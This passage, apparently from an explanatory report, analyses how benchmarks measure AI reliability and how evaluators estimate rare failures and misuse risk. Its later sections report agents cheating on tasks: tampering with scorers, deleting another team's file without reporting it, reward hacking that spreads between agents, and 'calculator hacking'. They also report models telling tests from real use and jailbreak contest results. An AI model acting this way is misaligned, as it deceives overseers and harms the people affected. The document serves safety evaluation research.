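This scatter also includes everything else that moves a score off the curve, such as an AI model being unusually good at chess. $\sigma_b$ has one value per benchmark, not one per model, so an erratic model and a steady one with the same average scores get the same index score. The 90% interval that Epoch AI publishes with each index score measures uncertainty in the capability estimate, not day-to-day variation in the model's work. The fit also caps benchmark scores at 99.9%, so it treats a model that fails one task in a thousand the same as one that fails one in ten thousand.

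Published benchmark scores can reflect a model's best run rather than its average. Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of 2 to 6 points between an agent's best and worst single-run scores, so a developer that ran a benchmark ten times and published the best result would overstate the average. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick results, and says the group's own tests and independent leaderboards reduce the problem.

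*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues against putting all ability on one scale, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models. It estimates four skills instead. Four scores could better describe a model that proves theorems but miscounts coffee mugs. However, each score is still an average, so the four together give no more information than a single average about how consistently the model performs when it repeats a task.

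### Princeton's aggregate

Rabanser's group at Princeton left accuracy out of their overall score, which gives equal weight to consistency, predictability and robustness. Consistency is an average of three parts, so outcome consistency (getting the same result on every run) counts for only one-ninth of the total. An agent that went from the lowest outcome consistency among the 15 models (0.55) to the highest (0.87) would gain less than 0.04 overall. This is probably one reason the overall score has risen so slowly.

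Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because averaging hides rare disasters. An agent that causes the worst harm in 1% of its runs would have a safety score of 0.99, and including that as a fourth equal part would raise its overall score from 0.80 to 0.85. They suggest that a company require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent leaves its trial phase, and higher levels where nobody reviews the agent's work. They concede that the equal weights are a subjective choice and advise users to look at the individual metrics.

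### How the weight decides the ranking

Suppose Model X averages 80% and has a pass^5 of 40%, while Model Y averages 75% and has a pass^5 of 65%. If pass^5 gets a weight of $w$ and the average gets the rest, X leads when

$$80(1-w)+40w > 75(1-w)+65w$$

which simplifies to $w < 1/6$. With a weight of 10%, X leads by 76 to 74. With 25%, Y leads by 72.5 to 70. More generally, if one model leads by $a$ points on the average and the other by $b$ points on pass^5, the order flips at a weight of $a/(a+b)$. The Intelligence Index and Epoch's index both set $w$ to zero, so they would favor X.

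Real models swap places in this way on AA-AnalystAgent, a set of 80 questions about spreadsheets and documents with five runs each. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) makes pass^5 the headline score. It argues that if an agent answers a question correctly only some of the time, someone still has to check the answer, which is the work the agent was supposed to remove. The benchmark doesn't count toward the Intelligence Index.

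At its launch in August, GPT-5.5 had the highest average, 66%, and Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^5, 54% to GPT-5.5's 50%. If the two scores were combined, GPT-5.5 would rank above Opus 5 as long as pass^5 had less than a third of the weight. Artificial Analysis concluded that reliability separates the top models more than raw capability does. Opus 5's 4-point lead over GPT-5.5 in pass^5 is weak evidence for this, because it amounts to only about three questions and could easily be luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro is better evidence, because it had the same 64% average as Opus 5 but a pass^5 of 41%.

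By December 3, a different model led each measure on Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*. GPT-6.2 Astra led on pass^5 with 62.5%, Inkling 2 Small on the average with 71.3%, and Inkling 2 Mini on pass@5 with 91.3%.

### Penalties for wrong answers

A benchmark can also reward reliability by deducting points for wrong answers but not for "I don't know". This requires no repeated runs, but it measures a different kind of reliability from consistency. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is perfectly consistent but still loses points.

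Under ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, a wrong answer and a blank both earn zero, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this trains models to guess when they are unsure, and that adding a few hallucination tests won't help while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. The paper proposes telling the model the penalty in advance. A right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above $t$. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points.

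Penalizing wrong attempts works only if a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones, and on GAIA the confidence ratings of Gemini 3.5 Flash separated the two little better than chance. Where a proof checker or a test suite can easily reject failures, the penalty would also discourage the attempts that are unlikely to succeed but reveal a model's ceiling.

AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1 point. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the net score as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because it leaves out every question the model got right:

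$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}$$

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows the difference. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that K3's hallucination rate was 51%, up from 39% for Kimi K2.6. The third and fourth rows of the table are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

| | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 |
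|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 33% | 46% |
| Hallucination rate | 39% | 51% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 26% | 28% |
| Partial or no answer | 41% | 26% |
| Net score | +6 | +18 |

Out of every 100 questions, Kimi K3 got 13 more right and only one or two more wrong. The higher hallucination rate still matters because when the model doesn't produce the right answer, it is now more likely to give a wrong one than to hold back. But a user who asks a typical mix of questions will see hardly any more errors.

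The hallucination rate also creates an odd incentive in the Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. On version 1.1 of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it gets about 22% of the 3,000 questions wrong and leaves about 300 blank or partly answered. If it learned to answer 100 of those 300 correctly and nothing else changed, its accuracy would rise by 3.3 points, adding 0.33 points to its Index score. But its 660 wrong answers would now make up 77% of the questions it didn't get right, up from 69%, which would subtract 0.40 points. Its Index score would fall slightly even though it knew more and made no new mistakes. Using the net score in the Index would avoid this.

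### What each way of reporting hides

A single weighted index doesn't show whether a model's score comes from reliability or from peak performance. Tailoring the weights to the user helps only partly. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for fields such as law and finance, with weights based on how often each capability comes up in that field's work. But frequency is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake would do.

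A minimum threshold prevents a high average from making up for a low floor. A pass^5 minimum of 60% would admit Y and exclude X. But a threshold hides how far a model is from the line, and a model whose true pass^5 is exactly 60% would clear it only about half the time. Pass/fail grading of a single task also hides how close a model came. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that isn't in the Intelligence Index, typically has 55 criteria per task, and a judge gives a document that misses one criterion the same zero as a document that misses all of them. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes pass rates that allow one or two misses.

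Reporting the average, pass@k and pass^k in separate columns hides the least information. But readers then have to decide how to weigh the three scores, and a developer can advertise whichever one its model leads on.

The remaining option is to let users decide how heavily to penalize failures. The next table does this for two leading models on AA-Omniscience. Based on the published scores, Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong, compared with 68% and 22% for Claude Fable 5.1.

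| Cost of a wrong answer, if a right one is worth 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 57 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. A year earlier, Claude models had the opposite profile. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, while OpenAI's and xAI's scores depended more on accuracy.

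If X and Y each attempt every task, X scores higher whatever the penalty for failure, because it fails 20% of the time and Y fails 25%. Their pass^5 scores don't affect this result. Y's consistency helps only if the user can act on it, for example by testing each recurring task five times and giving the model only those it passed every time. Y would then do 65 of every 100 tasks. If it kept succeeding on them, it would score 65 points at one point per success, while X would score $80-20c$ on all 100 tasks, where $c$ is the penalty for a failure. X is better if $c$ is below 0.75, and Y is better above that. This somewhat overstates Y's score, because a model that succeeds on a task 90% of the time still has a 59% chance of passing all five trials.

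Using a fixed penalty per failure also assumes that the user knows how much harm a failure causes and that every failure causes the same amount. These assumptions are least accurate for rare, severe failures.

### When only the floor still separates models

Benchmarks now saturate quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that leading models gained 30 points on Humanity's Last Exam in a single year. It also found four companies within 25 points of each other on Arena, a leaderboard that rates models by people's votes between pairs of answers. A 25-point lead means winning about 54% of the votes. According to the report, competition will probably shift toward cost, reliability and performance in particular fields.

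On a saturated benchmark, a model's floor can be the only thing left to measure. If one model succeeds 98% of the time on every task and another 99.5%, both have a pass@5 of nearly 100% and their averages differ by only 1.5 points, but their pass^5 scores are 90% and 98%. Google DeepMind's elementary questions are already at this stage, since the top five models all have a family pass@4 of 100%. On very hard benchmarks, where pass^5 is near zero, only the average and pass@k can distinguish models.

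Retiring an easy benchmark therefore discards the tasks best suited to measuring the floor. For example, the Intelligence Index leaves out 30 physics problems, but Artificial Analysis still runs them five times for each model, so it could report pass^5 on those 30 next to the average on the hard 40 without extra runs. Five runs of 30 problems would be enough to detect a 5% failure rate, but telling a 1% rate from a 0.1% rate would take many more runs.

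## Which score to use when assessing risk

Which score to use when assessing risk depends on the consequences of a failed run. Someone trying to misuse a model may lose nothing when an attempt fails, so the model's ceiling matters most. If a company's agent wipes a customer database, thousands of successful runs don't undo the damage, so the company needs to know how often the worst failures happen.

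| Situation | What a failed run costs | Score to use |
|---|---|---|
| A misuser can retry cheaply and recognize a success | Almost nothing | Pass@k, with $k$ set to the number of attempts the person could make |
| Every stage of a long operation must work, and nobody can check the stages | The whole operation | Success rate on the complete operation |
| An agent does ordinary work | Anything from nothing to irreversible damage | Rate of failures at each level of severity, times the number of runs |

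### When a misuser can try again

A model with a 5% chance of completing a harmful task will probably fail the first few times. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1-0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, that failures have no consequences, and that the person using the model can recognize a success.

If failures are costly, retrying helps much less. Suppose each failure has a probability $d$ of ending the project, perhaps because it uses up something the person can't replace. Someone who keeps going until they succeed or have to stop will succeed with probability

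$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}$$

where $p$ is the success rate per attempt. With $p$ at 5%, the result is 84% if one failure in a hundred ends the project and 34% if one in ten does.

Real attempts are also far from independent. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the AI security company Gray Swan's public record of its safety tests, includes results from contests in which people try to get models to break their safety rules. In a November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 200 would succeed at least once 99.7% of the time. Participants sent over 1,200 messages each on average, but only about a quarter ever succeeded. Many may have sent only a few messages, but differences in skill probably explain much of the gap.

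The same problem affects scores for safeguards. Gray Swan's benchmark of safeguards against chemical misuse reports the chance that they fail on a single attempt, which is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Someone who keeps trying would have a higher chance of success than these figures, but a lower chance than the formula for independent attempts gives. Evaluators need to measure the failure rate over many attempts directly.

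### When every stage has to work

An operation with ten stages, each with a 70% success rate, succeeds only 2.8% of the time. If the success rate per stage rises to 95%, the operation succeeds 60% of the time, even though the model can't do any stage it couldn't do before. The same compounding makes long tasks hard for agents.

Retries can make up for low reliability here too, if the person can tell which stages have worked. With up to three attempts at each stage, a 70% success rate per attempt becomes 97.3% per stage and 76% for the whole operation. The whole operation is then more likely to succeed than it would be with a 95% success rate per stage and no retries. The floor therefore matters most when mistakes stay hidden until the end, or when a failed stage can't be repeated.

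### How developers test for dangerous capabilities

Developers testing for dangerous capabilities try to find a model's ceiling through elicitation, which includes giving the model suitable tools, trying different prompts and scaffolds, and letting it work for a long time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the developer's report on the model's safety tests, shows how repeated attempts are used in this process. The table gives the three main cybersecurity tests.

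| Test | Runs per task | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Professional-level security challenges | 16 | Pass@12 |
| 15 exercises on simulated networks | 16 | Share of exercises with at least one success |
| 34 exercises on real flaws in web applications | 3 | Pass@1 |

The first two tests measure the ceiling. One success in 16 runs gives a pass@12 of 75% by the unbiased formula, and one success on a network exercise earns full credit. But 16 runs can still miss a real ability, because a model with a 5% success rate would fail all 16 44% of the time. GPT-5.4 passed 11 of the 15 exercises and the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12, which is very weak evidence that GPT-5.4's ceiling is lower.

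OpenAI uses the third test to measure consistency. It explains that a model that needs many attempts costs more to use, and that defenders may detect the repeated attempts. But pass@1 is an average, so it doesn't show whether the model repeats its successes. Pass^3 would show this, and OpenAI could calculate it from the same three runs.

An outside test reported in the same card shows how far an average can fall below the ceiling. The security company Irregular gave GPT-5.4 up to 1,000 turns on each of 11 long scenarios. Its average success rate was 11%, but it solved five of the 11. The second figure is more relevant for someone who could retry and recognize a success.

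OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks. OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 as High because the model had met the preliminary threshold on each of the three tests, so OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached that level. OpenAI also describes its results as a lower bound, since better prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal more ability.

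A model may refuse questions it could answer, which makes its ceiling harder to measure. OpenAI therefore reported two scores for GPT-5.4 on a multiple-choice test of practical biology knowledge. The model scored above the experts' score of 80% when refusals counted as correct and below it when they didn't. Anthropic sometimes avoids the problem by testing a version of its model with reduced safety training.

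Anthropic's biological and chemical thresholds describe what people could do with a model. According to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company restricts Mythos 5.1 to vetted users and releases the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.1, with stronger safeguards.

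Both thresholds implicitly require reliability. A person with basic training can't easily pick the one good answer out of twenty, and a model standing in for an expert has to be right often enough for others to act on its advice.

Thresholds for AI research raise a similar question. OpenAI asks whether a model is equivalent to a good mid-career research engineer. One of its tests uses 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The best model scored 8.33% on pass@1. OpenAI could run a model many times on such a problem, but that would help only if its staff could recognize the right diagnosis. Anthropic looks for a lasting doubling in the pace of AI development that it can attribute to AI. This measure counts gains in the floor and the ceiling by their actual effect, but only after that effect appears.

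### A higher floor under the same ceiling

Suppose a new model is more reliable than the last one but can't do anything new. One view is that it crosses no new threshold, because a persistent misuser could already get the same results from the old model by retrying. The opposing view is that greater reliability lets less skilled people get those results and makes longer autonomous work possible.

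Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 5.5 is close to the first view. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on biology and chemistry and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was also below CB-2 and released it with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. Anthropic based this conclusion on nearly unchanged capability, so the case doesn't show how it would treat a large gain in reliability alone.

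A calculation supports the second view. Suppose an upgrade raises a model's success rate on a harmful task from 5% to 60%. For an expert who can try 100 times and recognize a success, the chance of getting at least one rises only from 99.4% to almost 100%. For a novice who has to act on the first answer, the chance of success rises from 5% to 60%. An assessment based on pass@100 would find almost no change in risk, although the number of people who could cause harm might have grown greatly.

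Irregular's results suggest that something similar can happen with long operations. GPT-5.2 solved four of the five hardest short challenges, and GPT-5.4 solved all five. On the 11 long scenarios, GPT-5.2 solved one and GPT-5.4 solved five. These numbers are small, and Irregular attributes the gain to better planning and to keeping track of the situation over long work, so it isn't purely a gain in reliability. But an evaluator who looked only at the hardest short challenges would have seen much less progress.

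OpenAI reached different risk conclusions for these two models. GPT-5.4 was its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had found that past incidents that caused severe harm each required consistency, along with the ability to find serious flaws and automate an operation from start to finish. If consistency is a bottleneck, a model could cross the threshold by becoming more reliable.

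An unchanged ceiling is therefore reassuring only if the test covers whole operations and allows enough runs. In the ten-stage example, a model with a 70% success rate per stage would have a 63% chance of failing all 16 runs of the complete operation. At 95% per stage, it would almost certainly succeed at least once. Evaluators would then see the gain in reliability as a higher ceiling, but they would miss it if they tested only the separate stages and reported pass@k.

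### Rare failures in ordinary use

For accidents and misbehavior, by contrast, the rare bad run matters most. If an agent fails badly once in 10,000 runs, a million runs will produce about 100 such failures, but a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of containing none. By the rule of three, 1,000 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. That could still mean up to about 3,000 failures in a million runs.

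*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with more than a billion people running agents, a one-in-a-billion failure could still happen many times. Its examples of such failures include deleting a live database and making an irreversible financial transaction.

#### Testing a new model on old conversations

Ordinary safety tests can't show how often a model will misbehave in use, because they concentrate on difficult prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI developed to estimate this:

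1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, and remove information that identifies the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Use another model to grade the replies, and count how often each kind of misbehavior occurs.
5. After release, repeat the count on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

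The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts also covers, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2 on only 11 of the 20 kinds. It did better on the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least half, beating that forecast on eight. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues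 traced most of this error to differences between the simulated software and the real product, and estimate that without those differences their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

The method also makes it harder for a model to recognize a test and behave differently. When GPT-5.2 had to judge whether records came from tests or real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

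Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and databases. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the agent's tools, and gave it the original record, a copy of the code and examples of past tool responses. Another model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. When the simulating model had all these aids, the judging model chose the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

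OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-5.4 and estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, not counting other safeguards. Even this seemingly very high floor implies about 466 violations per million replies.

A simulation of this size still can't measure the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance that it appears is about 10%, and a grader would then have to notice it.

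#### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A test in which nothing goes wrong can still show how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. The paper estimates each request's elicitation probability, the chance that one reply shows the unwanted behavior, by sampling many replies or by calculating the chance of a particular reply from the model's token probabilities.

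Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for the riskiest requests, it often follows the pattern

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-\gamma}$$

They estimate $C$ and $\gamma$ from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend the curve to larger values of $n$.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has one above 0.1%. The formula then predicts that one request in 10,000 will exceed 0.56% and one in 100,000 will exceed 2.1%. Even if the test produced no failures, a deployment of 100,000 requests will, according to the forecast, probably include one that fails about 2% of the time.

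Even small probabilities add up across requests. If each request $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

With 100,000 requests that each have a 1-in-20,000 chance, this comes to 99.3%, although no single request is likely to cause a failure.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a method that fits a standard bell curve to all the scores did worse, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, while their method did so 34% of the time.

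Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one specific reply, which takes little compute to calculate but omits other harmful replies. In a smaller experiment that counted any reply containing a key term, the method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice scenarios. The average error was 5 percentage points, rising to 14 on questions where no test prompt had made the bad choice more likely than not.

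The method assumes that future requests resemble the test requests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that a forecast may be inaccurate when deployment includes a rare kind of input that was missing from the test. It proposes training agents so that forecasts of their worst failures become more accurate, and reports little or no loss of safety or performance from this training.

Another approach is importance sampling. An evaluator can sample from an altered version of the model that fails often, then correct for the alteration by weighting each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model fails in 10% of runs and the average weight of those failures is 0.001, the estimated rate for the original model is 1 in 10,000. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* warns that deliberately causing severe failures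 may be dangerous even during a test. The estimate will be too low if the altered model rarely produces the kinds of failure the original is prone to.

All these methods need a description of the failure to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) instead estimates the chance that the next output will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. Alan Turing and I. J. Good's classic estimate of such a chance divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If five kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 outputs, the chance that the next output shows a new kind is about 0.5%. The 2026 method gives an upper limit on this chance that holds with high probability, and updates it after every output, so testers can see whether more testing is likely to reveal new kinds of failure.

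### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's tracker, which launched on December 1, 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each version of a scenario is run five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it.

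The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios.

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be chance. Neighboring models are harder to rank. The interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average can also hide a serious weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could mean that it cheats very rarely everywhere, or that it cheats in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. In the second case, a company whose work resembled that scenario would see a much higher rate. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which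 helps users check for this.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for rule-breaking in the records of its own evaluations, and describes the resulting rates as lower bounds because monitors can miss cheating. It also warns that a constant cheating rate doesn't mean constant risk. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI expects more capable models could find ways to cheat that cause more harm and are harder to detect. Expected harm depends on how often an agent misbehaves, which reflects its floor, and on how much damage its misbehavior can do, which depends partly on its ceiling.

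Multiplying a single agent's cheating rate by the number of agents in a team can also greatly underestimate how many will cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

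### Failure targets from aviation and industry

Risk assessments should also weight failure rates by severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes roughly estimating risk by multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by how common the situation is in real use and by the harm per failure. In its example, a model fails on about 1 in 100 prompts designed to make it reproduce copyrighted text, and about 1 in 1,000 infringements leads to legal consequences. The chance of legal consequences is then about 1 in 100,000 for each such prompt, and lower for the average prompt because most users never send one of this kind.

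Reported incidents vary widely in severity. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents and uses a language model to grade them. The model rated 40.7% as negligible and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people are more likely to post about serious failures. The collection also doesn't include the number of runs that went well, so it can't be used to estimate how often severe failures happen.

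Multiplying a failure's probability by its severity can change which failure matters most. A $10 mistake in one run out of 1,000 costs an average of 1 cent per run. A $10 million mistake in one run out of a million costs an average of $10 per run, although it is 1,000 times rarer.

US guidance for large airliners sets a separate limit for each level of failure severity. Major failures should occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours, hazardous ones less than once in 10 million, and catastrophic ones less than once in a billion. Rabanser and colleagues cite the catastrophic limit. They also cite SIL 4, the strictest level in an industrial safety standard, and give its probability of dangerous failure as below 1 in 100,000. For equipment that rarely has to act, the standard's own SIL 4 range is slightly looser, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 each time the equipment has to act.

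Separate limits for each type of failure would work well for AI agents. A company could accept a badly formatted report in 1% of runs but an unauthorized payment in only one run in a million. It then couldn't use a drop in formatting errors to excuse a rise in unauthorized payments.

Aviation's numerical targets are much harder to apply to language models. Showing by testing alone that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or over 340,000 years. Aircraft engineers avoid this by calculating the risk from the failure rates of components. Two independent systems that each fail once in about 32,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Two copies of a language model don't offer that protection, because they often make the same mistake. Rabanser and colleagues also note that US regulators require flight-critical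 software to run deterministically, and language models often don't.

Independent barriers around the model are more promising. Suppose an agent tries to delete live data once in 1,000 runs, and a separate permission system wrongly allows one such attempt in 10,000. If the two failures are unrelated, the company would lose data about once in 10 million runs. It can also test an ordinary permission system much more thoroughly than it can test the agent.

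Even a very low failure rate per run can allow frequent failures when a model is used at large scale. If one in a billion runs ends in catastrophe, a service with a billion runs a day would have about one catastrophe a day. A developer therefore needs to limit the total number of severe failures as well as the rate per run.

### Whether people check reliable systems less

People may check an agent less carefully as it becomes more reliable. Researchers in aviation and industrial control call this automation complacency: operators who watch a system that almost never fails can be slow to notice when it does. The number of failures that get through depends on both the agent and the reviewer:

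$$\text{undetected failure rate} = \text{failure rate} \times \text{share of failures that reviewers miss}$$

Suppose an agent fails in 10% of runs and reviewers miss 5% of the failures. An upgrade lowers the failure rate to 1%, but the reviewers relax and now miss half of the failures. Undetected failures occur in 0.5% of runs both before and after the upgrade, so customers are no safer. If the reviewers stopped checking altogether, that rate would double to 1%.

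It is uncertain whether reviewers of AI agents relax this much. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic survey of over 80,000 people, in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the burden of checking its work. That burden gives people a reason to stop checking once an agent seems dependable, but the survey doesn't show how many do.

A company can measure the effect by adding known errors to the work its reviewers see and counting how many they catch. Airport security services test their screeners this way, by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. If the share of errors caught falls after an upgrade, the company can require an independent check before any irreversible action.

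## What gains in reliability say about AI progress

If people still have to check everything an agent does, it saves less labor than its benchmark scores suggest. Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Stephan Rabanser at Princeton argue in *New Paper* that this may help explain why agents have had only gradual economic effects despite doing so well on benchmarks. They call their findings tentative and say low reliability is only one of several causes.

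### How unreliability could hold back economic effects

Their argument depends on the difference between augmentation and automation. Augmentation means a person reviews the agent's work, as when a programmer reads its suggestions and can throw away a bad one. In automation, the agent acts without review, for example when it answers customers or runs part of a factory. An agent that sometimes fails can be a useful assistant long before a company can trust it to act alone, but the largest labor savings come from automation.

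The explanation holds only if reliability has improved slowly and companies are holding back largely for that reason. The evidence for slow improvement is mixed. Princeton's overall reliability score has risen slowly, but newer agents repeat many more of their successes on the airline tasks.

How long the barrier lasts depends on how reliability improves. Extending Princeton's trend in a straight line would bring agents to perfect reliability in three years. Narayanan and his coauthors reject the straight line because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. On GAIA, the reliability score rose from 0.69 to 0.84 between March 2024 and May 2026. At that pace, it would reach 1 in a little over two years. If the gap between the score and 1 keeps shrinking by the same proportion instead, the score would take about 17 years to reach 0.999.

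Success rates may improve faster than that score. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 131 days, Ord's curve implies that the average failure rate on tasks of a fixed length will fall tenfold about every 14 months. With a logistic curve with a slope of 0.56, the same fall would take about 26 months.

*New Paper* acknowledges that the other parts of reliability might stop mattering if accuracy got high enough. It says agents acting alone in high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and expresses doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level.

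The lag could also arise because benchmark scores overstate what agents can do, for instance if models saw the test questions in training. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) describes claims, which Google denies, that Gemini 4 does worse in real use than its scores imply. A model with inflated scores would lack the ability they imply, and making it more consistent wouldn't help.

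Habits also affect how much people use agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. These researchers presumably have much the same agents, so the agents' reliability can't account for most of the roughly tenfold difference. Some of it must come from the kind of work they do and how comfortable they are with delegating. Fortune (2026) describes most of OpenAI's users as sparing and hesitant, with a few who run many agents at once.

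### What agents finish without help at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) is among the best evidence on how well agents do real work. The company estimated how often agents finish its researchers' tasks without anyone stepping in.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A September OpenAI post in the same series explains how the company made its earlier estimates. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It measured difficulty by estimated human working time. The November figures use an updated method. If that method also leaves out uncertain outcomes, the results will mostly describe work that is easy to judge, and agents may do worse on the rest.

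The success rate varies greatly by type of work. EconoTimes reports that from August 1 to October 18, it was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. This resembles agent A, which always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others, although the averages don't show whether an agent would fail the same task again. A researcher who knows this pattern can delegate the monitoring and write the serving code themselves.

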